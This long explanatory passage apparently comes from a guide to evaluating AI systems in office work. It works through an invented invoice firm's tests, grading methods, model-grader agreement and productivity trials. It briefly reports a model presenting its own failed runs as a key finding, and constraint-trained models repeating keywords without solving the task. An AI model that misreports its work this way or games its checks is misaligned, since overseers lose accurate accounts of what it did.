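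In a smaller study that used five language models and 118 rewritten news headlines, judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. The task was unusually hard because participants couldn't use any word from the target headline unless it was also in the original, whereas users can normally ask for a particular word. Participants also had to match a single target, while people at work are often happy with any of several outputs. The 17% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often users fail in practice.

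Developers can easily make a model more steerable by limiting what it can produce. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image model to fewer random starting points, users came closer to their targets, but the model could no longer make as wide a range of images. A buyer should therefore ask what a tightly controlled product can no longer produce.

In 2026, researchers began to estimate reachability without human participants. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates, with statistical guarantees, which outputs a given steering method can reach. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Gemma3-4B, received repeated feedback on how formal its text should be. After five rounds, the formality levels it could reach from at least 90% of starting points covered barely half of the range. Such a test can show that a target is out of reach, but not whether a busy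 clerk would find the right feedback.

The invoice firm can borrow the design of Vafa and colleagues' study. A developer first gets the configuration to handle credit notes properly and saves the resulting records. Each of the four clerks then gets the original prompt, the target records and three attempts to reproduce them. Four people are too few for a meaningful percentage, but if none succeeds, the firm knows it will need a developer for changes like this one.

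### Changing one routing rule

The firm can now test the rise in the department heads' limit from €5,000 to €6,000. All the figures are again invented.

1. The firm picks 50 invoices that the change should affect, with totals above €5,000 and up to €6,000. It adds 200 that should stay the same, including some at exactly €5,000.00 and €6,000.01.
2. Before any run, a clerk writes down the correct record for each invoice under the new rule.
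3. The firm runs all 250 invoices with the old prompt, again with the old prompt, and once with the new prompt. It keeps the model version and settings the same and alternates between the three runs, so that a temporary fault doesn't hit only one of them.
4. A program compares the records field by field, and a clerk grades every record that changed.

The second run with the old prompt shows how much the records vary when nobody has edited anything.

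| Comparison | Approver changed as intended | Invoices with any other change |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt and old prompt again | 0 of 50 | 8 of 250 |
| Old prompt and new prompt | 47 of 50 | 22 of 250 |

One of the three missing changes is the paper merchant's invoice for €5,040. The model recorded the net amount, €4,200, so it had already chosen the department head under the old rule. The approver is now right by luck, and the total is still wrong. If the firm only counted changes, it would wrongly attribute this missing change to the edit, so it also needs the clerk's list of correct records. The other two invoices are for just over €5,950 and still go to the finance director. If the model is in effect using a limit of €5,950, the limit has risen by €50 less than the requested €1,000, a miscalibration of 5%.

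Of the 22 invoices with other changes, three also changed in the unedited rerun, so 19 changed only with the new prompt. Five changed only in the rerun. If the edit had no side effects, an invoice would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The clerk finds that 14 of the 19 have lost their purchase-order numbers. Two others now have the right date instead of a wrong one. The firm lists these two improvements separately instead of subtracting them from the harm, because nobody asked for them.

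The configuration therefore fails both parts of the control requirement in the firm's test plan. The developer can try a different wording and test it on new invoices. A better solution is to move the routing rule from the prompt into a few lines of code that select the approver from the recorded total. The clerk could then change the limit without editing the model's instructions. The model would still have to handle rules that depend on reading the invoice, such as sending disputed deliveries to the buyer. The firm can use the same test for those rules and for any prompt change after release.

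### When control lowers quality or carries out a mistake

Demanding tight control may lead a model to satisfy the constraints but neglect the task. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey checkable constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a model had to solve a problem about flower prices and include certain keywords, but it repeated the keywords over and over without solving the problem.

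Goldstein and colleagues used the same kind of training on another small model, and the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 as its reward reached the maximum. They argue that this happened because the training rewarded only constraint checks. When they also rewarded the required content, the answers didn't shrink in this way, even with prompts in a similar format. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two training sets covered different topics.

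Pyatkin and colleagues tried a different remedy, a bonus for answers that a second model rated highly. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, losing about three-quarters of its gain. Some trade-off between following constraints and answer quality may remain, at least with this method. An evaluator can detect it by grading the whole output as well as checking the constraints, as the clerk does with the changed invoices.

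The other objection is that a highly controllable system also carries out its user's mistakes, such as a limit of €60,000 typed instead of €6,000. A model that ignored suspicious instructions might prevent this, but it might also ignore a legitimate increase, and the firm would not know which limit was in force. It is safer to keep the system controllable and have a separate program check instructions before they reach it. The program can refuse any limit above €10,000 unless the finance director confirms it.

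The matched runs provide another check. Suppose nine of the firm's 300 randomly sampled invoices are between €5,000 and €6,000, and 36 are between €5,000 and €60,000. If the head of accounts sees before the edit takes effect that it will reroute 36 invoices instead of about nine, the extra zero is easy to spot. A mistake that affects only one small supplier could still go unnoticed, because the sample might not include any of that supplier's invoices.

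## Grading finished work against a professional standard

A clerk can grade an invoice record by comparing six fields with the PDF, but much office work has no single right answer. Suppose the invoice firm also wants its model to write to suppliers about faulty invoices. The paper merchant has charged for 60 boxes at €70 each but delivered only 54. The letter should ask for a credit note of €504, which is €420 for the missing boxes plus 20% tax. Two good clerks would write different letters, and the head of accounts would sign either. A grading method has to accept these differences and still reject a letter that would cost the firm money.

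### Four ways to grade a letter

Here is how two invented drafts might fare under four common methods. Draft A is polished and courteous but asks for €420 because the model left out the tax. Draft B asks for €504 in stiff, slightly repetitive prose.

| Method | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the file, the address and the invoice number | Pass | Pass |
| A grader marks ten rubric items, such as "asks for the right amount" | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
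| An expert compares the draft with a clerk's letter, without knowing who wrote which | Prefers the draft | Prefers the clerk's letter |
| The head of accounts accepts or rejects the draft | Reject | Accept |

Checking with a program suits work that leaves a definite trace, such as a changed record or a sent email. In Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, agents work in simulated customer databases, inboxes and calendars, and a program compares the final state with fixed criteria. A program could also search the letter for "€504" if someone had worked out the amount beforehand, but it couldn't easily tell whether the letter would offend a supplier the firm wants to keep.

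A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader marks as met or unmet. It shows the developer what to fix and allows partial credit. But it misses anything its writers forgot to list, and simply counting the requirements met gives a wrong amount the same weight as a clumsy sentence. The firm could fix the weighting problem by failing any work with a wrong amount.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that detailed rubrics were often insufficient for grading freelance projects. Work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Rubrics work better when the items are facts. In APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, a model checks each answer against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider this reasonable because the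 items are relatively objective.

In a blind preference test, experts choose between two letters without knowing who wrote them. They don't need a list of criteria, because they can recognise a good letter without being able to say exactly what makes it good, and they can't mark a letter down because a machine wrote it. However, experts who don't check the letters against source documents, such as a delivery note, may choose the better-written letter even if its facts are wrong. The result also depends on the quality of the human work, since a model can beat a careless clerk with a letter that nobody should send.

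An accept-or-reject grade is closest to the decision the firm has to make, but it gives the developer little information, because an empty file and a letter with one wrong figure are both rejected. The grade also depends on who gives it, as METR's study with maintainers showed.

It helps to ask whether a rejected piece is worth repairing. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article and gave the model about 40 comments over two rounds. The article improved in some ways, but it had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start from scratch.

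### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

That article was one of three tasks in a February 2026 trial by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The researcher judged each result by whether they would use it, and none passed. A web version of an economic model looked convincing but gave very different forecasts from the original. An agent that copied an article to a publishing site invented the footnotes.

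In October, Epoch ran a larger test with 11 tasks and six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas the tasks covered: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model got one attempt per task, with no human help. Epoch then graded the work by hand, using rubrics based on what it expects of its staff.

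Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer had made a clean, simple one. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

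In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. In analysing a data center, two Claude models did meet the lower but still professional standard that Epoch expects of a contractor.

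The 17-point gap is useful to a buyer because the index did not show it. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain it. Suppose the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.5 points (25/√11), so chance could easily produce a five-point lead, but a 17-point lead would be hard to explain that way.

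The result comes from one organisation, Epoch, which chose the tasks, wrote the standards and supplied the graders. The 11 tasks cover only a small part of its work. Another research group might care less about chart style or more about the speed of a first draft. The test is also harsher than ordinary employment because it allows only one attempt, while a new hire can ask questions and revise.

Models can rank differently on other work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite weak results in software engineering, and the paper describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. The two tests differ in both tasks and grading, so their results don't contradict each other. The invoice firm can't use either ranking to predict which model will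 write better letters to suppliers.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the way to automation

A model that averages 65% could have done 65% of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest completely, or it could have met 65% of the requirements on every task. An employer could hand over 65% of the tasks in the first case and none in the second. Epoch's October results are close to the second case. Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

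The requirements a model misses may also be the hardest ones. In Epoch's test, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that can earn rubric points for clear writing and tidy charts even though its main conclusion is false.

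The time a model saves isn't proportional to its score either. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and a model meets 13 of 20 rubric items (65%). If those items represent only four hours of work, the employee still has six hours left. Finding out which parts are sound might take another two hours, so the model would save two of the original ten hours, or 20%, and if the checking took four hours, the model would save no time.

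The last few points of a score can therefore matter more than all the earlier ones. On a rubric of 20 independent items, raising the success rate on each item from 95% to 99% would increase the share of perfect work from 36% to 82%.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task could no longer distinguish between the best models or show what they still had to learn, so it made sense to drop it. But the remaining scores now understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If a test keeps only unsolved tasks, its headline result can stay at zero while the organisation automates one task after another. Readers would see this progress only if Epoch published a list of retired tasks alongside the average.

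Hong and colleagues suggest that such thresholds may explain why AI's economic effects have been smaller than its benchmark scores would imply. They expect larger effects as AI meets the standard on more tasks.

### Clients, maintainers and blind experts

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts choose between a model's file and a professional's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the professionals who created the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a customer's quote.

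One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that grading took about an hour per question. In the first results, the human experts narrowly won. The models lost mostly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and less often because they made factual errors.

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was beating the professional's work in 60% of comparisons and tying in another 14%. GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 10 points if only wins count and by 3 if ties count too. Brand and Burnham favour counting ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on good human work. They add that little is known about whether the experts judged each file as a paying customer would or were swayed by its appearance.

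The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter test, which is whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's output as the commissioned work. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had done them for real clients. The projects include animations of a set of earbuds, a musical arrangement and interior designs for an apartment. The freelancers took 29 hours on average. Evaluators read the brief, compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and rate the AI's work as not acceptable, acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, or better.

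The scale's three verdicts don't clearly cover a logo that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough for the client. If evaluators reject such work, the score will be lower than the share of projects that clients would accept.

When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were relatively cheap, so Manus earned only 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991), according to Scale AI's figures.

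Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, also analysed hundreds of failed submissions. Some had several faults, so the shares of submissions with each fault add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Quality below a professional standard | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed work, such as a video that stops early | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, unusable or empty files | 17.6% |
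| Inconsistencies between files in the same project | 14.8% |

A program could catch most of the broken files and some of the incomplete work before a person reviewed them. It would be much less useful for the largest group of failures. In one project, the client wanted a different diamond cut in an existing picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new ones, which could have been valid image files but looked amateurish and didn't match each other.

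The test conditions may have caused some of the early failures. Agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The developers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Opus 4.6 also scored 4% in February 2026, the top score at the time. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so this figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in December.

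FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. METR's studies of merge decisions showed that this is a more demanding standard than passing the project's tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 49.1% in a comparison that its maker, Anthropic, published in November. Anthropic chose which models to include, so the comparison is better evidence of Fable's score than of its rank among all available models.

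| Test | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work that experts rate as good as a professional's, or better | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a reasonable client would accept, and that match the freelancer's | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a maintainer would merge | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
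| Epoch's rubric | Requirements met, averaged over tasks | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Epoch's employee standard | Tasks done well enough for Epoch to use | None (all six models, November 2026) |

Much of the difference between 74% and 4% comes from the tasks. GDPval's tasks are mostly office documents that take a professional about seven hours, while the Remote Labor Index has long multimedia projects, which models were weak at. Epoch's two results are better evidence of how the grading question affects the score, because both come from the same work by the same model. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements but completed none of the tasks to the standard.

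The invoice firm should choose what to measure based on whether anyone will edit the letters before they go out. If a clerk will edit each one, the firm mainly needs to know how long editing takes compared with writing from scratch. If the letters will go out unread, it needs to know what share the head of accounts would sign unchanged and how bad the others are.

### How the rating method affects human grades

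Even when people grade the same texts for the same qualities, their results depend on how they record their judgments. Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, compared six evaluation methods in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* Four of the methods produce scores and two collect comments. The researchers generated 20 answers from each of four older models to a question about an intranet page, then kept each model's best and worst. Twenty people graded these eight texts for honesty and comprehensibility, with five people assigned to each scoring method. Everyone could also write comments and gave an interview afterwards.

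| Scoring method | What a participant does | Average time | Estimated cost of comparing the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Rates each text separately | 26 minutes | €169 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | €2,179 |
| Yes-or-no judgments | Decides whether each text meets a criterion | 33 minutes | €2,492 |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better text in every possible pair | 61 minutes | €3,673 |

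GPT-4 came first overall with all four methods, and Mistral-7B came last. Llama-2-70B came second with three methods and Luminous Base with the fourth, pairwise choice. Popp and colleagues conclude that the rankings below first place varied considerably. How much they varied is unclear because the paper's correlations don't match its overall rankings. Best-worst scaling and direct rating put the four models in the same order, which should give a rank correlation of 1, but the paper reports 0.33.

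GPT-4 had the highest average grade, but other models wrote the best single answers. GPT-4's two answers usually got middling grades, and it came first because its worst answer was much better than the other models' worst answers. A firm that generates several letters and has a clerk pick the best might therefore prefer a different model from a firm that sends the first letter it gets.

Pairwise choice was slow because the number of pairs grows quickly. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs for *k* texts, or 28 for eight. Three of the five participants found it tedious or exhausting, and some people resorted to skimming. GDPval avoids this growth by comparing each output with a single piece of human work.

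Detecting a difference between the models would take an estimated 32 participants with direct rating and 299 with pairwise choice. Popp and colleagues derived these numbers from groups of five, so the true ratio could be quite different. For the invoice firm, an average direct rating of 4.1 out of 5 doesn't show whether the head of accounts would sign the letter, so the form should also include that question.

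### Checking a model grader against people

Grading many tasks by hand takes a lot of expert time. At an hour per task, one expert would need 1,320 hours to grade one model on all of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. Many evaluators therefore have another model do the grading, as IBM did in its study of automated workflows. Before relying on a model grader, they need to compare its grades with those of the person whose standard it is supposed to apply.

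Suppose the head of accounts grades 100 letters that the firm did not use to write the model's grading instructions. The model then grades the same letters without seeing the head's grades.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts accepts | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Head of accounts rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 88 letters. That sounds good, but a program that accepted every letter would agree with the head of accounts on 80. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

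κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their acceptance rates but gave their verdicts independently. The chance that both would accept a letter is 0.80 × 0.88, and the chance that both would reject it is 0.20 × 0.12, so *p*ₑ is 0.728. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.728) ÷ (1 − 0.728), or 0.56. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the program that accepts everything would get 0.

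Whether 0.56 is good enough depends partly on how well people agree with each other. If the head of accounts and an experienced deputy reach only 0.60 on the same letters, the model agrees with the head nearly as well as the deputy does. The firm might then do better to clarify its standard than to look for another grader.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94% among the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The evaluators may well have been careful and consistent, but this percentage alone can't show it. Kappa, or separate agreement rates for accepted and rejected work, would be more informative.

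The firm should also look at the two kinds of error separately. Its model grader accepts 97.5% of the good letters (78 of 80) but also half of the bad ones (10 of 20). If it accepts 90% of the next 1,000 letters, the firm can correct for these errors:

share of good letters = (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (0.975 − 0.50) = 84%

This estimate is rough because the sample had only 20 bad letters. The grader could actually accept anywhere from about 30% to 70% of bad letters, which would put the corrected figure between 73% and 89%. Grading more bad letters by hand would narrow the range. In any case, a grader that accepts half of the bad letters shouldn't be used to decide which letters go out unread.

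Using several graders can reduce random errors. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a test in which a panel of three judges grades each piece of work criterion by criterion. If three graders were each wrong on 20% of letters and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 10%. But a majority vote would not correct an error that all three made, such as overlooking missing tax.

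Model graders have some known biases that the firm can test for. They may favour whichever of two letters comes first, so the firm should present each pair in both orders and count a preference only if it stays the same. They may also favour longer letters, which a clerk can test by padding a few with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the grades go up. The grader also needs the invoice and the delivery note, because the letter alone doesn't show whether €420 or €504 is the right amount.

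A model grader's bias toward its own writing is a more serious fault, because it can change which model the firm buys. In Epoch's November test, models rated their own output above better human work. The firm can check for this bias with 40 pairs of letters in which the head of accounts preferred a clerk's letter to the model's. Suppose a grader based on the same model chooses the model's letter in 18 pairs, while a grader from another company does so in 8. The second grader is better, but it is still wrong in a fifth of the pairs, so a person should keep grading a sample of the letters, including some that the model grader accepted.

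## Testing usability with people at work

A clerk may take longer to fix the system's draft of a letter than to write one from scratch, even if the head of accounts would sign the result. Grades for finished work don't include that time. To find out whether the system helps, the firm has to watch its clerks use it on normal work and compare their results with and without it.

### The parts of usability

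The three parts of usability (results, effort and satisfaction) match effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in ISO 9241-11, an international standard that dates from 1998. The 1998 edition, as quoted by the usability consultancy Userfocus, always defines them for specified users, goals and settings. The second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), treats usability as an outcome of use, so a product's usability depends on who uses it, for what and where. The same tool may suit an experienced clerk, who notices at once that a letter leaves out the tax, but fail a temporary worker who doesn't know the tax should be there.

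The ISO standard divides effectiveness into accuracy and completeness, and efficiency covers time, human effort, money and materials. The standard doesn't prescribe an evaluation method, so a firm has to choose its own measures. The invoice firm could measure the effectiveness and efficiency of writing its letters to suppliers.

| Part of usability | Measure | How the firm gets it |
|---|---|---|
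| Effectiveness | Accepted results | The head of accounts grades the letters after the clerks have edited them |
| Effectiveness | Errors that slip through | The firm counts wrong amounts in letters that clerks have approved |
| Efficiency | Total time | Software records the minutes from opening the case to approving the letter, including prompts, checks and repairs |
| Satisfaction | Clerks' ratings and continued use | Clerks fill in a short questionnaire, and the firm counts how often they still choose the tool after two months |

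Errors that slip through are the hardest to count because nobody notices them at the time, but the firm can plant some to estimate how many the clerks catch. Suppose it warns the clerks that a few drafts next month will contain deliberate mistakes, then changes the amount in 20 drafts and stops those letters before they go out. If the clerks catch 16, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. The rate in an ordinary month is probably lower, since the warning makes people more careful.

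Continued use of the tool is a sign of satisfaction only if the firm doesn't require the clerks to use it.

### When a tool saves time

Suppose a clerk takes 12 minutes to write a letter by hand. With the model, the clerk spends 1 minute on the prompt and 3 minutes checking the draft, plus 10 minutes on repairs if the draft fails. All these figures are invented. If a share *f* of drafts fail, the average time per letter in minutes is

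1 + 3 + 10*f*

This is less than 12 only when *f* is less than 0.8, so the tool saves time only while fewer than 80% of drafts fail. In general,

break-even failure rate = (time by hand − prompting time − checking time) ÷ repair time

Slower checking lowers the limit. With 10-minute repairs, each extra minute of checking takes 10 percentage points off it.

| Minutes to check a draft | The tool saves time while fewer than this share of drafts fail |
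|---|---|
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 7 | 40% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 11 | The tool never saves time |

The 80% limit is a break-even point, not a quality standard. At a failure rate of 75%, the average letter takes 11.5 minutes, so the clerk saves only 30 seconds and spends most of the time on repairs. The limit drops to 67% if the clerk discards failed drafts and starts again, because each failure then adds 12 minutes instead of 10.

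The formula assumes that the clerk catches every failure. Suppose 20% of drafts fail, a careful 3-minute check catches 95% of the failures, and a quick 1-minute check catches half. The average letter takes 5.9 minutes with the careful check and 3 minutes with the quick one, so the quick check would look better in a test that measured only time. But 10% of all letters would go out with a fault after the quick check, compared with 1% after the careful one. If each faulty letter takes an hour to sort out with the supplier, the average time rises to 6.5 minutes with the careful check and 9 minutes with the quick one.

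Clerks working on the six-field invoice records spend nearly all their time checking them. The test plan requires an average of under two minutes per invoice. If 3% of records fail and each takes three minutes to repair, repairs add only about 5 seconds to the average. At 2,000 invoices a month, cutting the failure rate to 2% would save the clerks one hour a month. If the screen highlighted where on the page each value came from, and this cut checking from two minutes to one, they would save 33 hours a month. At this level of accuracy, the firm should improve the screen before paying for a better model.

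Someone other than the tool's user may also have to spend time checking its output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so firms' software output rose less than coding productivity did. If the invoice firm timed only the clerks, it would similarly miss any extra time the head of accounts spent reading the letters.

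### Experiments with set tasks

In a controlled experiment, people do a set task with a known answer and are randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Bean and colleagues published such a study of medical decisions in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any other source they liked.

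The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised), these people chose the right course of action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. Participants and models gave each other incomplete information, and participants had trouble using the models' suggestions.

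Expert users can have the same difficulty. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model did well on its own, but access to it did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the tool. Running the model alone on the same cases separates the model's mistakes from failures in how people use it, which a field trial usually can't do. In Bean's study, a more knowledgeable model could have improved only a little on 94.9%, so most of the possible gain lay in the conversation between people and the model.

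But the participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models are also old, and a current one may ask better follow-up questions, though only a new experiment with people can show how much that helps. The invoice firm can use the same design before launch. Each clerk handles ten old disputes with known amounts, five with the model and five without, and the model also answers all ten alone.

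### Trials in people's own work

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks that they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time. Economists had forecast 39% shorter times and machine-learning researchers 38%, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

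The trial tested skilled people on work they knew well, with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows developers down today. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

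Selection is a bigger problem than the width of the intervals. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, so some AI enthusiasts did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

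Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 10% less time with AI, the other half take 60% less, and all of them take equally long without it. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer withholds every task in the 60% group, the trial measures only 10%. Because withholding tasks can lower the measured saving, Becker and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound and their data are very weak evidence of the true saving.

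Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their work, such as the amount of documentation or tests, differed between the two conditions. A firm that records only time would miss that difference, so it should also grade a sample of the work from each condition.

The invoice firm can avoid the worst selection problems because clerks don't choose which suppliers send faulty invoices. Software can assign each case to "model" or "no model" before a clerk sees it. Suppose that, after a week of practice, the clerks write 40 letters with the model and 40 without it, and that times vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/40), or about 1.3 minutes. If the letters with the model take 5 minutes less on average, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4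 to 7.6 minutes. That is precise enough for a decision about these four clerks, but four people are too few to predict how new staff would do.

### Perceived and measured benefit

The developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, although they had just done the work. Waiting for an answer may feel shorter than typing the same code, and people may remember a task that AI finished in a minute more clearly than several where they had to fix its mistakes. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, but the size of the error is a good reason for companies not to rely on questionnaires to measure time savings.

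People's estimates have risen since. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Because these estimates are of value rather than time, they could exceed any speed-up without contradicting the trials. METR has some doubts about their size. An early look at people's public output suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated, and METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

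Satisfaction and results can also diverge in a classroom. UMass Amherst describes a study of two sections of an economics course, one with 29 students who used AI with structured guidance and one with 28 who didn't use AI. The students with AI were more engaged and confident, but the researchers found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation, which is as large as the effect of many successful tutoring programs.

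The firm should still collect the clerks' opinions, because a clerk who finds the tool exhausting will stop using it or stop checking its work properly. It should use those opinions to measure satisfaction and logged times to measure speed.

### Three field trials of AI tutors

A field trial introduces the tool into an institution's normal routine and measures outcomes for everyone who was offered it, including those who did not use it. Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers schools in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers the University of Maryland. All three report effects in standard deviations (SD), so that results from different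 tests can be compared. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | How students got the tutor | How much they used it | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Teachers built it into half of their mathematics lessons | 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours | Up 0.26 SD |
| Tennessee, 2 years | It was one click away during remedial mathematics sessions | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | Up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
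| Maryland, 1 semester | It was an optional assistant on the course website | About 15% of students tried it | Down 0.37 SD among sections of the same course |

A trial in Sierra Leone randomly assigned 48 classrooms, with 1,763 students, to use Google's Gemini or not. Teachers introduced each lesson's aims, had pairs of students work with Gemini on a shared device, led a discussion and summed up. The effect of 0.258 SD has a wide interval, from 0.027 to 0.488. Google has an interest in the result, but it registered the analysis in advance and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Some data is missing. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel.

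The 0.258 is an "intention-to-treat" effect, an average over all students in the classrooms with Gemini, however much they used it. If the students who fell short of 12 hours had gained nothing, the average gain for the others would be 0.258 ÷ 0.69, or 0.37 SD. Google and Fab AI's estimate for completing 12 hours is 0.380 SD. Comparing heavy users with light users directly would be misleading, because keen students practise more and score higher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes this problem in a study of Goblins, another AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less, but without random assignment it is unclear how much of that difference Goblins caused.

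The Tennessee trial is longer, and its usage records are more informative. Students in 18 middle schools who were behind in mathematics practised in daily sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos. Khanmigo, its AI tutor, gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. Although 96% of students tried it, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Most of the others were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

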